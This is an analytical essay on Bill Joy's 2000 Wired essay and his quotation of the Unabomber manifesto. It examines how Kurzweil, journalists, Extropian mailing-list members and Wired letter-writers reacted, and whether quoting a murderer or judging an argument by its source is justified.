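Kurzweil (2000) answered the essay that October in *Promise + Peril*. He said that he shared Joy's concerns and had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention, but he rejected giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology. He mentioned Kaczynski as the man who would give up all technology, and said that the senselessness of Kaczynski's tactics only underlined the futility of his position. A few lines later, he quoted at length the manifesto's argument that nobody can separate good technology from bad. He introduced the quotation with "One observer wrote" and identified the writer only afterward, saying, "The observer I am quoting is Kaczynski."

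This time the delay was plainly deliberate. Kurzweil acknowledged that readers might "properly resist" Kaczynski as an authority, but said he was right about how deeply the benefits and risks of technology are entangled. Kaczynski had written that industrial society cannot be reformed "in favor of freedom." Kurzweil had kept those words in his book, but here he replaced them with an ellipsis. The shorter version omits the value Kaczynski was trying to defend, so it sounds like a neutral remark about engineering.

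Kurzweil and Kaczynski draw opposite conclusions from the premise that technology comes only as a whole. On that premise, people have reason to keep all of it or give up all of it, depending on whether they think it does more good than harm. Joy's proposal lies in between and requires that people can give up some parts and keep others. Kurzweil used Kaczynski's argument against Joy, who had also been willing to quote Kaczynski.

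But Kurzweil did not fully accept the premise. He supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed rule that engineers should not build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Another safeguard would require tiny machines to get their copying instructions from a secure central computer. Both ideas depend on engineers being able to remove some of the bad parts. Kurzweil thought that he and Joy differed only over how broad the limits should be, a much smaller disagreement than either had with Kaczynski.

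### Did Joy need the passage?

Joy's main argument does not depend on the passage. He most fears germs and tiny machines that copy themselves, and the individuals or small groups who might release them, by accident or on purpose. This danger does not require people to become dependent on machines, because an engineered plague would be just as deadly in a society that made all its own decisions.

Joy's case can easily be explained without Kaczynski. Douglas Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, did so that October in a newspaper article announcing a lecture by Joy in Princeton, New Jersey. Dixon covers Kurzweil's influence, the speed of progress in computing, the three technologies, the danger of self-replication and the proposal to give up some research. He leaves out Kaczynski, and the argument is no weaker for it. He calls the essay "Joy's manifesto," apparently without meaning to allude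 to Kaczynski's. The article is short, however, and also omits most of Joy's personal story.

Joy also had more respectable sources for nearly everything he feared. He quotes Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, on artificial bacteria that could reduce the living world to dust within days. He draws on Moravec for the replacement of humans by robots. Kurzweil himself says in an earlier dialogue that a typical graduate program in biotechnology will soon have everything it needs to create self-replicating pathogens, and that the ability to replicate greatly multiplies the danger. When the invented reader asks there why people don't simply avoid pursuing this technology, Kurzweil tells her to explain that to a cancer patient. Kurzweil's book therefore already contained the main danger Joy warned about, his remedy and the standard reply to it, in pages that had nothing to do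 with Kaczynski.

The passage is more useful for robotics, the third of Joy's fields. Most people do not want machines to replace them, and Moravec's story about competition does not explain why they would let the competition begin. Kaczynski's explanation is that people drift into it, because handing a little more over to machines seems like a good idea at each stage. Joy could have made this point in a few sentences of his own, but he would then have had to decide whether to name his source, and he could have been accused of hiding it if he did not.

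Joy also had a simpler reason to include the passage. It had frightened him, and much of the essay is a memoir of how a technologist became frightened. It also made a gripping opening. *"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," a quarter century later*, by James Pethokoukis, quotes Wired's own 2009 description of the essay as "a hair-raising intellectual trip from Kurzweil to Kaczynski." Wired took both names from the first few pages, though Joy spends far more of the essay on nanotechnology, the atomic bomb and arms control.

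Joy first treats Kaczynski as someone whose reasoning deserves a hearing, but later uses him as an example of the kind of person who must never get hold of the new technologies. Joy did need Kaczynski for this second role. After his dinner with Hillis, Joy remembers *The White Plague*, a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a new disease in revenge. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy adds in parentheses. A few paragraphs later, he warns of the "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals."

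Kaczynski was highly educated and patient, he worked alone, and the police failed to find him for 17 years. In that time he killed three people with homemade bombs, and Joy argues that someone like him with an engineered germ might kill millions. This is a guess, since nothing in the essay suggests that Kaczynski wanted to start an epidemic. But it has some basis, because he accepted in the manifesto that the collapse he hoped for would kill a great many people.

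Joy's two uses of Kaczynski are consistent, since a violent man can reason well, but they interfere with each other. Joy first asks readers to set aside Kaczynski's crimes and consider his writing, and soon afterward asks them to think about those crimes and imagine something worse. The warning about dangerous individuals would also have worked without the quotation, because it depends on the bombings, which Joy could have described in a sentence, and not on Kaczynski's beliefs about intelligent machines.

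## How did readers react to the quotation in 2000 and 2001?

Joy's essay made news within days, but the quotation from Kaczynski drew little of the attention. Most reporters mentioned him briefly before discussing plagues and self-replicating machines, while most critics attacked the proposal to give up research. Technology enthusiasts on an internet mailing list emphasized the link with the Unabomber the most, and they had other reasons to dislike the essay. Few records survive of the reaction on radio and television or in private email, so there may have been more anger than the surviving texts show.

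### The first news reports

Of the early reports, the one in The Washington Post gave Kaczynski the most prominence. Joel Garreau's *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (2000) described Joy's essay on Sunday, March 12, two days before it went online. In the fourth paragraph, Garreau wrote that Joy was "essentially agreeing, to his horror," with a core argument of the Unabomber, that advanced technology threatens the human species. Joy had been more careful, vouching only for the reasoning in three paragraphs of the manifesto. Garreau then moved on from Kaczynski to robots, nanotechnology and engineered plagues. He did not mention that the Post had published the manifesto four and a half years earlier.

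In The New York Times the next day, Markoff mentioned Kaczynski only about two-thirds of the way through. He reported that Joy condemned the bombings and thought technologists had not adequately addressed the issues Kaczynski raised. But Markoff ended one quotation at "I saw some merit in the reasoning," leaving out the next words, "in this single passage." Readers of either newspaper could easily have thought that Joy agreed with much more of the manifesto than he did.

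Reuters put "Kaczynski's ideas" in a subheading but discussed him in only one clause below it, which says that Kaczynski partly shared Joy's dark vision. The reporter also collected opinions from executives at a technology conference in Arizona. Steve Kirsch, the founder of the search company Infoseek, complained that research was too slow and that "lives are going to be lost." Steve Larsen, a software executive, agreed with Joy that technologists neglect the long-range consequences of their work. None of the executives Reuters quoted mentioned Kaczynski.

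Joy's comparison to Albert Einstein received more attention than the Unabomber quotation. Joy had told Garreau that he meant his warning to recall the letter Einstein sent President Roosevelt in 1939 about the possibility of an atomic bomb. The host of *Good Morning America* repeated the comparison when he introduced Joy, and The Times of London also repeated it. Jim Fehlinger (2000) complained about it in *Bill Joy: enemy of the Singularity?*, a post to a mailing list. Fehlinger had read only the two newspaper stories. Both mention Kaczynski, but Fehlinger ignored him and objected to Joy's "sanctimonious self-aggrandizement."

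By April, reporters could write about the essay without mentioning Kaczynski. Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) opened with mass destruction and machines taking over the world. In *Valley to Bill Joy*, written for Wired News, Lakshmi Chaudhry (2000) found Silicon Valley unimpressed by the essay, but nobody quoted in the article gave the quotation as a reason. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology expert, called relinquishing the technology impossible and foolish because other countries might develop it anyway. Moravec said people would turn into robots, which he called "both inevitable and desirable." Joy told Chaudhry that ordinary people seemed to understand his point better than the industry did.

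*Joy, to the World*, by Virginia Postrel, an editor at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, was one of the harshest published attacks on the essay, but it also gave Kaczynski little attention. Postrel mentions in passing that Joy "snagged" one of his scenarios from the Unabomber manifesto. She summarizes the scenario as people depending on wonderful robots and boring themselves to death, which combines Kaczynski's drift into dependence with his separate account of life under a kindly elite. Her subtitle calls the essay a "childish manifesto," but she argues almost entirely against Joy's proposal of relinquishment and doesn't use the scenario's source to discredit him. She argues that enforcing relinquishment would require constant surveillance of every garage, basement and bathroom on Earth, and she calls Joy's prescriptions naive and totalitarian. George Gilder, who had hosted the conference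 where Joy met Kurzweil, and Richard Vigilante did base a moral charge on the quotation.

### Who had "pounced" on it?

The British technology news site The Register reported a bigger fuss. Its March 17 article, *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, said that "sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals," had pounced on the extract from Kaczynski. The article said this missed the point, because Joy's thesis was about the risks of future technology. It recommended the essay as "scary stuff," but doubted that a robotic world was possible within its readers' lifetimes.

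The Register did not name the sensationalists or the rivals, and none of the main news reports fits the description. Garreau came closest, but he gave Kaczynski only one sentence in a long story. When Markoff asked Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft, one of Sun's fiercest competitors, for his opinion, Myhrvold did not use the quotation against Joy. The Register's remark may have referred to gossip or to online discussions, where people were less restrained. It is evidence that someone in the industry was talking about Kaczynski that week, but it is weak evidence of a campaign.

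### The Extropians

The Extropians were technology enthusiasts who hoped that science would let people live far longer and become more than human. They looked forward to much of what Joy wanted to give up, and discussed it on a public mailing list. Late on March 13, John Clark (2000) started a discussion there called *Luddites are everywhere!* He wrote that Joy, "after expressing sympathy for the ideas if not the methods" of Kaczynski, had recommended limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Clark considered this a standard Luddite view, bizarre only because it came from a founder of Sun.

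Clark was fair about the methods, which Joy had condemned, but "the ideas" suggests the whole manifesto, including its call for revolution. The summary also reached people before the essay did. Max More (2000), the president of the Extropy Institute, quoted it in full in his reply and said he had not yet read Joy's essay. More added that the writer Charles Platt was already criticizing the magazine for publishing the essay, in messages to a private Wired mailing list that included Joy. More did not give Platt's reasons, so it is unclear whether Platt objected to the quotation.

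The programmer Hal Finney (2000) posted the first long critique an hour and a half after Clark's message. He copied Clark's line about Kaczynski at the top but did not comment on it. Finney called Joy's essay a one-sided polemic in a calm style. He thought Joy had ignored comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a less capable party can find a niche by specializing. He also thought Joy had ignored the poor people who would suffer and die if economic growth stopped. He suggested that Joy give away his fortune and spend a few years as a subsistence farmer in Zaire before lecturing anyone about growth.

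The economist Robin Hanson (2000) turned the discussion to the quotation the next morning. Hanson disliked the essay too, and compared Joy to a grumpy grandfather who thinks the world is going to hell because the young are different. But he found it curious that people were shocked to agree with something Kaczynski had written. He pointed out that nobody would be shocked if Kaczynski had written that the sun would rise tomorrow, and asked why someone who does evil things must be wrong about everything.

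Dan Fabulich replied that the examples were poorly chosen, because Kaczynski's belief in sunrises had nothing to do with why he sent bombs, while the beliefs he shared with Joy were an important part of the cause. Chris Hibbert (2000) made a related point in April, writing that Joy would have said so differently if he had agreed with Kaczynski about raising children. Hibbert argued that the only reason to mention Kaczynski was as an "icon of anti-technology theology," so agreeing with him about technology was significant, unlike agreeing with him about the weather.

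Finney took Fabulich's point much further in a second post on March 14. He argued that someone who expected humanity to destroy itself could consider a bombing campaign "completely justified," and that Kaczynski's problem was that he was ineffective. He called Kaczynski "a piker," or small-time operator, next to Joy, who he claimed wanted to build a vast surveillance state and keep billions of people poor. Finney said this would kill far more people than a few mail bombs had.

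This was the list's most hostile use of the link between Joy and Kaczynski, and it has obvious faults. Kaczynski picked people and tried to kill them, while Joy proposed inspections and a code of ethics. The deadly side effects of those proposals were Finney's own prediction. Finney's argument about justification also undermines itself. If a few bombs could not change the course of history, as he said, they could not save anyone, so even a person who shared all of Joy's fears would have no reason to send them.

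A week later, the discussion had moved from Kaczynski's ideas to the way people talk about him. Peter McCluskey suggested that people who rush to say they disagree with Kaczynski may not trust themselves to separate his reasonable arguments from his unreasonable ones, or may lack the reputation for others to trust them to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), who later became a leading advocate of halting the development of advanced AI, was blunter. He wrote that Kaczynski is a "bad guy," that people earn social points by saying bad things about bad guys, and that anyone who mentions a redeeming quality becomes a target too. He thought these condemnations show loyalty to a group and have nothing to do with whether the bad guy is right.

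Yudkowsky offered no evidence, and the list was a partial exception, since Hanson had defended listening to Kaczynski and nobody in these exchanges called Hanson a sympathizer. But Yudkowsky allowed for that by saying that praising an enemy was a modern habit, confined to "small groups of peculiar individuals."

Opinion about the essay was divided even on this list. Zero Powers (2000), who claimed to be as keen on far-out technology as anyone there, was glad that Joy had spoken up. Powers understood Kurzweil to put the chance of avoiding extinction at about 50 percent, and did not want to flip a coin between immortality and "global sterilization." Powers did not discuss Kaczynski.

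Other readers online reacted more calmly. Steve Cisler (2000), writing to nettime, a mailing list for critics of internet culture, simply noted that Joy commented "quite a bit" on Kaczynski. On Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, the essay drew 408 comments. Some readers discussed the quality of vi, a text editor Joy had written in the 1970s, and a few addressed the quoted argument. One took its essence to be that the rich would kill or "zombify" the masses if they no longer needed them. The reader wrote that this was a claim about human nature rather than technology, and that Kaczynski gave no evidence for it. This is a good objection to the part of the argument about the elite, but not to the part about drifting into dependence on machines.

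Another Slashdot reader accused Joy of using Kaczynski "merely to evoke emotions" and thought the example weakened his argument, because Kaczynski, though brilliant and dangerous, had to teach himself to make bombs from simple materials and never came close to threatening the world. Governments carried out the mass killings of the 20th century. Joy expected the new technologies to change that, but the reader also thought that a man who hates technology is unlikely to spend years mastering it.

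### The letters in Wired

Wired printed about ten pages of responses in its July 2000 issue. Wired's *Rants & Raves* contains 85 of them. Only two of the writers name Kaczynski. A third alludes to the passage, and none objects to Joy quoting it.

One of the two was George Dyson, a historian of technology whose work Joy had cited. Dyson thought people were becoming parts of a machine rather than being replaced by one. He wrote that many of the things "the Kurzweils" hope for will never happen, and that many of the things "the Kaczynskis" fear have happened already. He treated Kaczynski as a representative pessimist and showed no more embarrassment about naming him than about naming Kurzweil.

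The other was Amy Larkin, an executive producer, who called the essay brilliant. She picked out the sentence in which Kaczynski imagines the objection that people would never be foolish enough to hand over all power to the machines. She replied that people had already surrendered their air, land, water and culture to one machine, the automobile. Kaczynski had used the car as a similar example in a part of the manifesto that Joy did not reprint.

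David Morton, a historian at Rutgers University, mentioned "others" whom Joy quotes on what an elite might do to everyone else, but did not name them. He complained that Joy did not seem to realize that he was part of that elite himself. The complaint was about Joy's position in society, not his choice of sources.

Wired's editors chose these letters, which the magazine called a sampling, so two in 85 doesn't measure how many readers cared about Kaczynski. The magazine also had reasons to make the response look serious. It was offering reprints, and its introduction described the essay as the start of one of the century's essential conversations. Many of the writers were eminent, including two Nobel laureates and the chief executive of Joy's company, and they may have been less likely than ordinary subscribers to write angrily about a murderer. According to the introduction, some readers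 "object to certain passages." Some of them may have meant the Kaczynski quotation, but none of the published letters objects to it.

The magazine may also have shortened what it received. The entry by Peter Trei, a software engineer, is a single sentence calling the essay "manna from heaven" for people who want more central control. Nearly the same sentence appears in a much longer message, *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research* (2000), which Trei had sent to two cryptography mailing lists in March. That message does not mention Kaczynski, but the magazine could have cut other writers' remarks about him in a similar way.

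Wired also printed criticism of the essay. Gregory Stock of the UCLA School of Medicine said that only a worldwide totalitarian regime could seriously delay these technologies. John Gilmore, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, predicted that a ban would work about as well as the war on drugs. Samantha Atkins, a software architect, promised to fight relinquishment by every means she had. Joy's critics therefore had plenty of objections that didn't involve the Unabomber, and at least some admirers could praise the essay without apologizing for him.

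The letters disappointed the Extropians. In *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a member of their mailing list counted 85 letters and said he had expected Wired's readers to "rake Joy over the coals as we have done here." But most were favorable, and even known technology enthusiasts had something good to say. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling approved of a technologist having his moral crisis before the disaster rather than after it. The member predicted that "relinquishment" would become a fashionable word for banning anything a pressure group disliked. He also wrote that many of the letters agreed with the forebodings of Joy "(and the Unabomber's)," though almost none of the letter writers had made that connection.

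The letters and the main news reports include no response from David Gelernter or any other victim of the bombings. The only words from a victim in the debate were the lines from Gelernter's memoir in Joy's footnote. Nothing indicates what Gelernter thought of Kaczynski's prose appearing in Wired, or whether any reporter asked him.

By early 2001, Joy was upsetting audiences for a reason other than the quotation. A news report that reached the Extropians list describes him telling a San Francisco audience that science should perhaps stop manipulating genes, even if a gene therapy might save a child from incurable cancer. He said people had "left the room" when he suggested letting someone suffer to protect the group. Relinquishment could mean accepting such suffering, and this offended people whether or not they had heard of the quotation.

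### Whose words were they?

In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, a December 2003 Wired interview with Spencer Reiss (2003), Joy said that some readers had misunderstood who was speaking in parts of the essay. He stood by everything he had written, but wished that people reading it on the web could tell more easily when he was speaking and when he was quoting someone else, "the Unabomber, for instance."

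The web was only partly responsible for the confusion over who wrote the passage. Joy names Kaczynski only after the quotation, so a reader who skimmed the essay or saw an extract could easily miss the attribution. In a copy that lost the indentation, the passage would also run into Joy's own prose.

One reader in the Slashdot discussion seems to have mistaken Kaczynski's words for Joy's. The reader quoted the sentence about people whose lives are so purposeless that someone has to re-engineer them, and objected that "the author" was wrong because people without jobs would have time for art, music and the stars. The reader may have meant Kaczynski, but never mentioned him and went on to discuss other references in the essay as if one person had written all of it.

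Kilty knew that the passage came from the manifesto but treated its claims as Joy's premises. He also wrote that Joy called his own concerns "New Luddite" thinking, although the phrase was Kurzweil's. In a later introduction to *Tidings of Joy (NOT)*, James Woudhuysen wrote that Joy's essay came "complete with a friendly reference to the Unabomber," which made Joy sound friendlier to Kaczynski than he was.

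The clearest mistake was attributing the passage to Kurzweil. More than a decade after the essay appeared, the blog Afflictor reprinted Kaczynski's text, beginning with its first sentence about computer scientists, and introduced it as "the Ray Kurzweil writing that spurred Bill Joy." The way Joy introduces the passage makes this an easy mistake. Another Afflictor post, *A Bomb Is Blown Up Only Once*, correctly attributes the passage to Kaczynski.

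## Was it wrong to quote Kaczynski, and does the source count against the argument?

Few readers complained about the quotation in 2000, but there is a serious case against it. Joy gave a murderer more readers. He may also have adopted the murderer's views, or tricked people into liking an argument before they knew who wrote it. Some people would also say that a claim from such a source deserves no belief. A reader could accept any one of these objections and reject the others.

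### An audience for a murderer

Kaczynski killed people partly to be read, and he said so in the manifesto. Barnett writes in *20 Years Later* that Kaczynski demanded publication because he felt the bombings had not made the public aware enough of the harm technology does. Every reprint gives him a few more of the readers he killed to reach, and other people with a cause may notice that violence won him an audience.

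The Times and the Post printed the manifesto under threat, and the danger was that the next bomber would expect the same trade. Joy made no such trade, because Kaczynski was in prison and nobody would die if Wired left the passage out. The manifesto had also been online for more than four years. But a reprint can still help a public text, because someone who would never have looked for the manifesto could come across part of it in Wired, with qualified praise from the chief scientist of Sun. Kaczynski could not have got that praise by threatening anyone, and it may have been worth more to him than another newspaper insert.

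Quoting a text is different from endorsing it. Fulano quoted a line from the same passage in 1996 while calling Kaczynski's politics "harsh, if naive." Joy went further and said he saw merit in the reasoning. That was a compliment to Kaczynski as a writer, though Joy condemned the bombings in the same paragraph.

Some terrorism researchers are much more careful. *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022), published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research center in The Hague, opens with a notice that it does not link to primary sources "for ethical reasons." Readers have to request them from the authors, who had cause to worry because the man who had just attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, had quoted Kaczynski. This policy makes sense for a text that urges people to act. The three paragraphs in Wired don't call for any action, though Joy's footnote told readers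 where they came from.

The philosopher Ole Martin Moen faced the same problem in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), his article on the manifesto in the journal *Bioethics*. He admits that discussing ideas spread by violence may help make violence an effective way to spread them. But Kaczynski's views were already widely known, partly because of a recent television series, and Moen thinks it is worst when many people know such views and nobody criticizes them carefully. By his account, only one other academic philosopher, David Skrbina, had discussed them in any detail. Skrbina did not endorse the violence but was very sympathetic to Kaczynski, so if critics stay silent, curious readers will find mostly admirers.

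Joy met only half of Moen's standard. He made it clear that Kaczynski was a murderer but hardly tested Kaczynski's reasoning, whereas Kurzweil argued with the manifesto for several pages. Joy's quotation would be easier to defend if he had followed it with a page on where the drift into dependence might stop. The worry about rewarding murder is a good reason to quote Kaczynski sparingly and answer him properly. It is a weaker reason never to quote him, since by 2000 the manifesto was already too well known to be made obscure by ignoring it.

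### Did Joy adopt Kaczynski's program?

George Gilder and Richard Vigilante were harsher in *Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!*, a 2001 article in the conservative magazine The American Spectator. They complained that Joy quotes Kaczynski "as if he were more than a demonic scrivener," and they called the essay the Unabomber's triumph. A scrivener is a clerk who copies documents, so they were denying that Kaczynski was a thinker worth answering.

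If the charge is that Joy had come around to Kaczynski's position, the two men's stated aims contradict it. Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial society, while Joy wrote that the Industrial Revolution had "immeasurably improved everyone's life" and wanted to keep nearly everything that came from it. Even in genetics, one of the three fields he considered dangerous, Joy thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. Kaczynski distrusted even helpful inventions. He accepted that few people would resist a technique for eliminating hereditary disease, but thought that many such improvements together would turn human beings into engineered products.

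Their methods had even less in common. Joy pointed to the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. He wanted inspections online as well as at laboratories, new protection for intellectual property so that companies could be open, and scientists brave enough to report wrongdoing. He had raised the subject at the Aspen Institute and suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up through the Pugwash arms-control conferences. Kaczynski described his strategy most fully in a 2016 book, *Anti-Tech Revolution*. As Moen summarizes it, a small, committed group would wait for a crisis, take charge and bring down the system, without scruples or fear of even nuclear war. Kaczynski told its members to take inspiration from the early Christian martyrs, Al Qaeda and the assassins of the Russian Revolution.

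Joy's limits would have been partly compulsory, with a worldwide system of inspections. He expected "strong resistance to this loss of privacy and freedom of action," and people who valued those freedoms had good reason to object. But such a system is close to the opposite of what Kaczynski wanted, because Kaczynski complained that large organizations already had too much power over people's lives, and Joy's proposal would have given them more.

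Kaczynski himself did not think Joy shared his conclusion. In *Forward to Technological Slavery*, he says he knows of no conventionally published writer who has explicitly recognized that only the collapse of technological society can prevent a greater disaster, and he blames such writers' timidity. He had discussed Joy's essay earlier in the same foreword, so he evidently did not consider Joy an exception.

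Joy and Kaczynski both thought that a series of sensible steps could end in catastrophe, and both would have given up some benefits to prevent it. Gilder and Vigilante were entitled to point out this overlap. But people who agree on a danger can disagree completely about what to do. Kurzweil accepted more of the manifesto than Joy did, yet concluded that people should keep developing the technology.

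The word "triumph" fits better if it means only that Kaczynski had won attention. He wanted serious people to discuss his ideas, and a famous computer scientist was now doing so in a magazine that celebrated technology. But this is the complaint about giving a murderer an audience, and it applies to Kurzweil at least as much as to Joy.

In a published reply to Gilder and Vigilante, Kurzweil agreed that relinquishing whole fields would be a mistake, but he thought they were wrong to dismiss the dangers, because he expected the technologies Joy feared to work. His argument was about what engineers would be able to build, and it does not depend on whether Joy should have quoted Kaczynski. He was also badly placed to judge the quotation, since Joy had found it in Kurzweil's own book.

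### Does holding back the name manipulate readers?

A reader who agreed with the passage might feel tricked on learning that the Unabomber wrote it. In Joy's defense, many people would have read it unfairly, or stopped reading, if they had seen Kaczynski's name first.

There is experimental evidence that the order matters. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) asked 435 people to read an invented news report that made a claim and later retracted it. The claim and the retraction each came from either a journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned the source just before they read each statement, and others learned it only afterward. Those who knew in advance gave more weight to the more credible source. For those who found out afterward, the source's credibility made no difference to their later judgments, although they had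 plenty of time to take it into account. Earlier research on persuasion, which Hey and colleagues review, found much the same.

Joy's delay in naming Kaczynski therefore probably helped the argument. Whether it helped unfairly depends on whether readers needed the name to judge the passage. People reading a news report need to know the source because they can't check the facts themselves, so those who ignored the late information about the blogger were making a mistake. Readers of Kaczynski's passage, however, can examine most of the reasoning without trusting him. The comparison is also rough, because Kaczynski is a notorious serial killer, and his name might make people reconsider when the word "blogger" does not.

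Joy also named Kaczynski immediately after the passage, so anyone who felt misled could reread it with the name in mind. Someone trying to manipulate readers would usually want to hide the name for longer. Kurzweil's later article, *Promise + Peril*, is harder to defend, because even readers who learned the name could not see that he had cut the words about freedom.

Other people have used the same kind of surprise to discredit someone. Reason's *Sources* (1997) advertised an online quiz called "Al Gore or the Unabomber?", in which readers guessed which man had written a given line. Both sample lines were about fulfillment, but the Unabomber's included the word "technology" in brackets where Kaczynski had written about surrogate activities, such as hobbies and careers that people take up mainly for satisfaction. The change made him sound more like Gore than he did in the manifesto. Quiz readers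 also only had to guess who wrote a sentence or two, whereas Joy gave his readers a complete argument and asked them to think about whether it was right.

Holding back a source's name can also hurt the writer. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans health messages from the Centers for Disease Control. They told some participants, either at the start or only at the end, that AI had generated the messages. Participants told at the start found the messages less credible and learned less from them, while those told at the end lost more trust in the agency. Readers may react differently to learning that a source is a murderer than to learning that it is AI, but Joy ran a similar risk. Delaying Kaczynski's name got the argument a fairer hearing but gave readers a reason to trust Joy less.

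The delay also kept readers from choosing whether to read a murderer's words. Some would rather not, and even Weinstein had put off reading the manifesto at first. A friend or relative of one of the victims might have had a more personal reason to avoid them. Joy could have warned readers in a sentence that the author was notorious and would be named at the end. This would have preserved most of the surprise and let people skip the passage.

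### When does the source of an argument matter?

Rejecting a claim only because of its source is known in philosophy as the genetic fallacy. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of someone who decides that a senator's reasons must be bad because she got the idea from a dream. The senator may still have good reasons, and the only way to find out is to listen to them.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why a bad source so rarely proves a claim false. Whether a priest or a convict says the cat is on the mat makes no difference to where the cat is. A belief taken from a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, has no proper support, but the toy is still right half the time. A belief is probably false because of its source only if that source is wrong more often than it is right, and such sources are rare. On this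 reasoning, Kaczynski's crimes cannot show that people will keep control of their machines. At most, they show that his opinion is no evidence either way.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that critics of genetic reasoning often go too far. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, he agrees that some attacks on a source are silly. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this against other countries' bans, despite overwhelming independent evidence that smoking causes cancer. But if a friend who suffers from delusions of persecution says the CIA is tapping his phone, Boudry thinks it is reasonable to stop taking him seriously, even though he might be right. Boudry's rule is that the origin of a belief is irrelevant only if there is solid independent evidence for the belief.

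Kaczynski's passage falls between these two cases. It is a forecast, and in 2000 nobody had evidence for it comparable to the evidence about smoking. But unlike the friend's claim, most of it can be judged without trusting the person who made it. Kaczynski says people will let machines make more decisions because those decisions bring better results. Whether that explanation is right has nothing to do with him, and readers can compare it with how people already behave, for example when drivers follow a navigation app along a road they would not have chosen.

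Other sentences do rest on his word, such as those about the elite that already controls the large systems and the purposeless life under the good shepherds. A reader who accepts them is trusting his judgment, so it is useful to know that he hated industrial society and had left it to live alone in a cabin.

Knowing who wrote the passage is also useful because Kaczynski chose which futures to describe. He was trying to persuade people that industrial society had no acceptable future, so he had a motive to leave out the pleasant ones, and the passage does leave out a democratic government that keeps control of the machines. A reader who knows Kaczynski wrote it has more reason to look for such gaps, but still has to find them by examining the argument. Kurzweil had motives too, since he built and sold the kind of technology he was praising.

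Readers can allow for a writer's motive by checking whether people with the opposite motive agree. Moravec, who had spent his career working on robots, also expected humans to lose out to them, though for different reasons.

Fabulich was right to tell the other Extropians that Kaczynski's beliefs about technology helped cause his crimes, and this may be a reason to handle those beliefs carefully. But a true belief can also lead someone to do something terrible. Whether these beliefs lead to violence depends on what else a person believes.

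### What Moen rejects and what he keeps

Moen argues that Kaczynski's reasoning goes wrong mainly because it relies on an ethical standard that Kaczynski never defends. Kaczynski treats problems caused by technology as grave harms but tends to excuse those caused by nature. For example, he admits that primitive people were powerless against disease but says they could accept the risk "stoically." Moen asks why modern people could not be just as stoic about their own problems. Kaczynski's answer is that disease is nobody's fault, whereas society imposes its problems on people. Moen thinks this difference might matter if Kaczynski were assigning blame, but Kaczynski is supposed to be comparing how well people live.

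By the same standard, the benefits of technology count for almost nothing. Average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late 18th century, and Moen credits vaccines, sewers and artificial fertilizer, among other inventions. He says Kaczynski considers only the negative effects. This is slightly unfair, because Kaczynski admits in the manifesto's second sentence that people in rich countries live longer, but he gives this little weight afterward. He also discounts people's legal freedom to go and live in the wild, as he did, because he says society destroys the value of the opportunity by giving it to them.

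Moen also rejects the claim that people must return to preindustrial life or face either extermination or a comfortable, empty existence. Kaczynski offers no argument that these are the only possible outcomes, and he says in his later book that no society can predict its own behavior for long. His revolution could work only if industrial society ended almost everywhere at about the same time. He believes that groups that use more technology defeat groups that use less, so any country that kept its factories would gain an advantage over the ones that burned theirs.

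Moen keeps two of Kaczynski's worries. One is that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do, just as nobody could have known that the printing press would help start the Reformation. The other is that people compete, so a group that holds back out of caution may lose to one that does not. Moen points out that these worries are now common among people who want to use technology to improve human beings. He mentions Joy as an early example of someone on the other side of the debate who raised them. He also cites Nick Bostrom, who thinks a race to build artificial intelligence could end in human extinction, and Julian Savulescu, who argued with Ingmar Persson that human moral instincts evolved for small tribes with spears and are inadequate for a world with modern weapons. Bostrom and Savulescu recommend more research on these risks, stronger institutions and more international cooperation.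 Savulescu would add surveillance and attempts to make people more cooperative, by biological means if possible, which Kaczynski would have considered part of the disaster.

To endorse Kaczynski's violence, someone who accepts the passage would therefore also have to believe that laws and treaties cannot prevent the danger, that a collapse would be worth the deaths it caused, and that killing people would help bring the collapse about. None of these claims is in the passage. Joy believed that treaties could work and called the killings murderous, so agreeing with the passage did not lead him to support violence. When Finney argued on the Extropians' list that a person expecting doom could consider bombing justified, he left out these additional beliefs.

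Accepting the passage doesn't commit a reader to the rest of the manifesto, but a reader might go on to it and be persuaded by that too. Sean Fleming, a Cambridge scholar quoted by UnHerd, says that a Mexican group continued Kaczynski's campaign and began sending bombs to scientists in 2011. Moen believes that careful criticism can often discourage ideological violence better than condemnation or threats. He gives no evidence for this, and it would be hard to test. But his paper does show that a writer can discuss Kaczynski without hiding his name or flattering him. Moen puts the Unabomber in his title, quotes some of the same lines about the good shepherds that Joy printed, and explains what is wrong with the theory behind them.

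### Could Joy have quoted someone else?

Kaczynski borrowed many of his ideas from respectable people. Fleming traces them to Jacques Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. Kaczynski himself named Ellul and Samuel Butler as forerunners. Joy could have drawn on any of these writers instead.

Quoting Ellul would have embarrassed Joy much less. Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023), which summarizes an essay by Stephen Hayward, notes that Israel's Holocaust memorial, Yad Vashem, honored Ellul for helping to save French Jews. Kaczynski wrote him letters, but Ellul never became an anti-technology radical. His book *The Technological Society* is about "technique," his term for every method people use to get things done efficiently. Joy could have used it to argue that technology escapes human control,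 but he would have had to apply the idea to intelligent machines himself, which would have taken some space.

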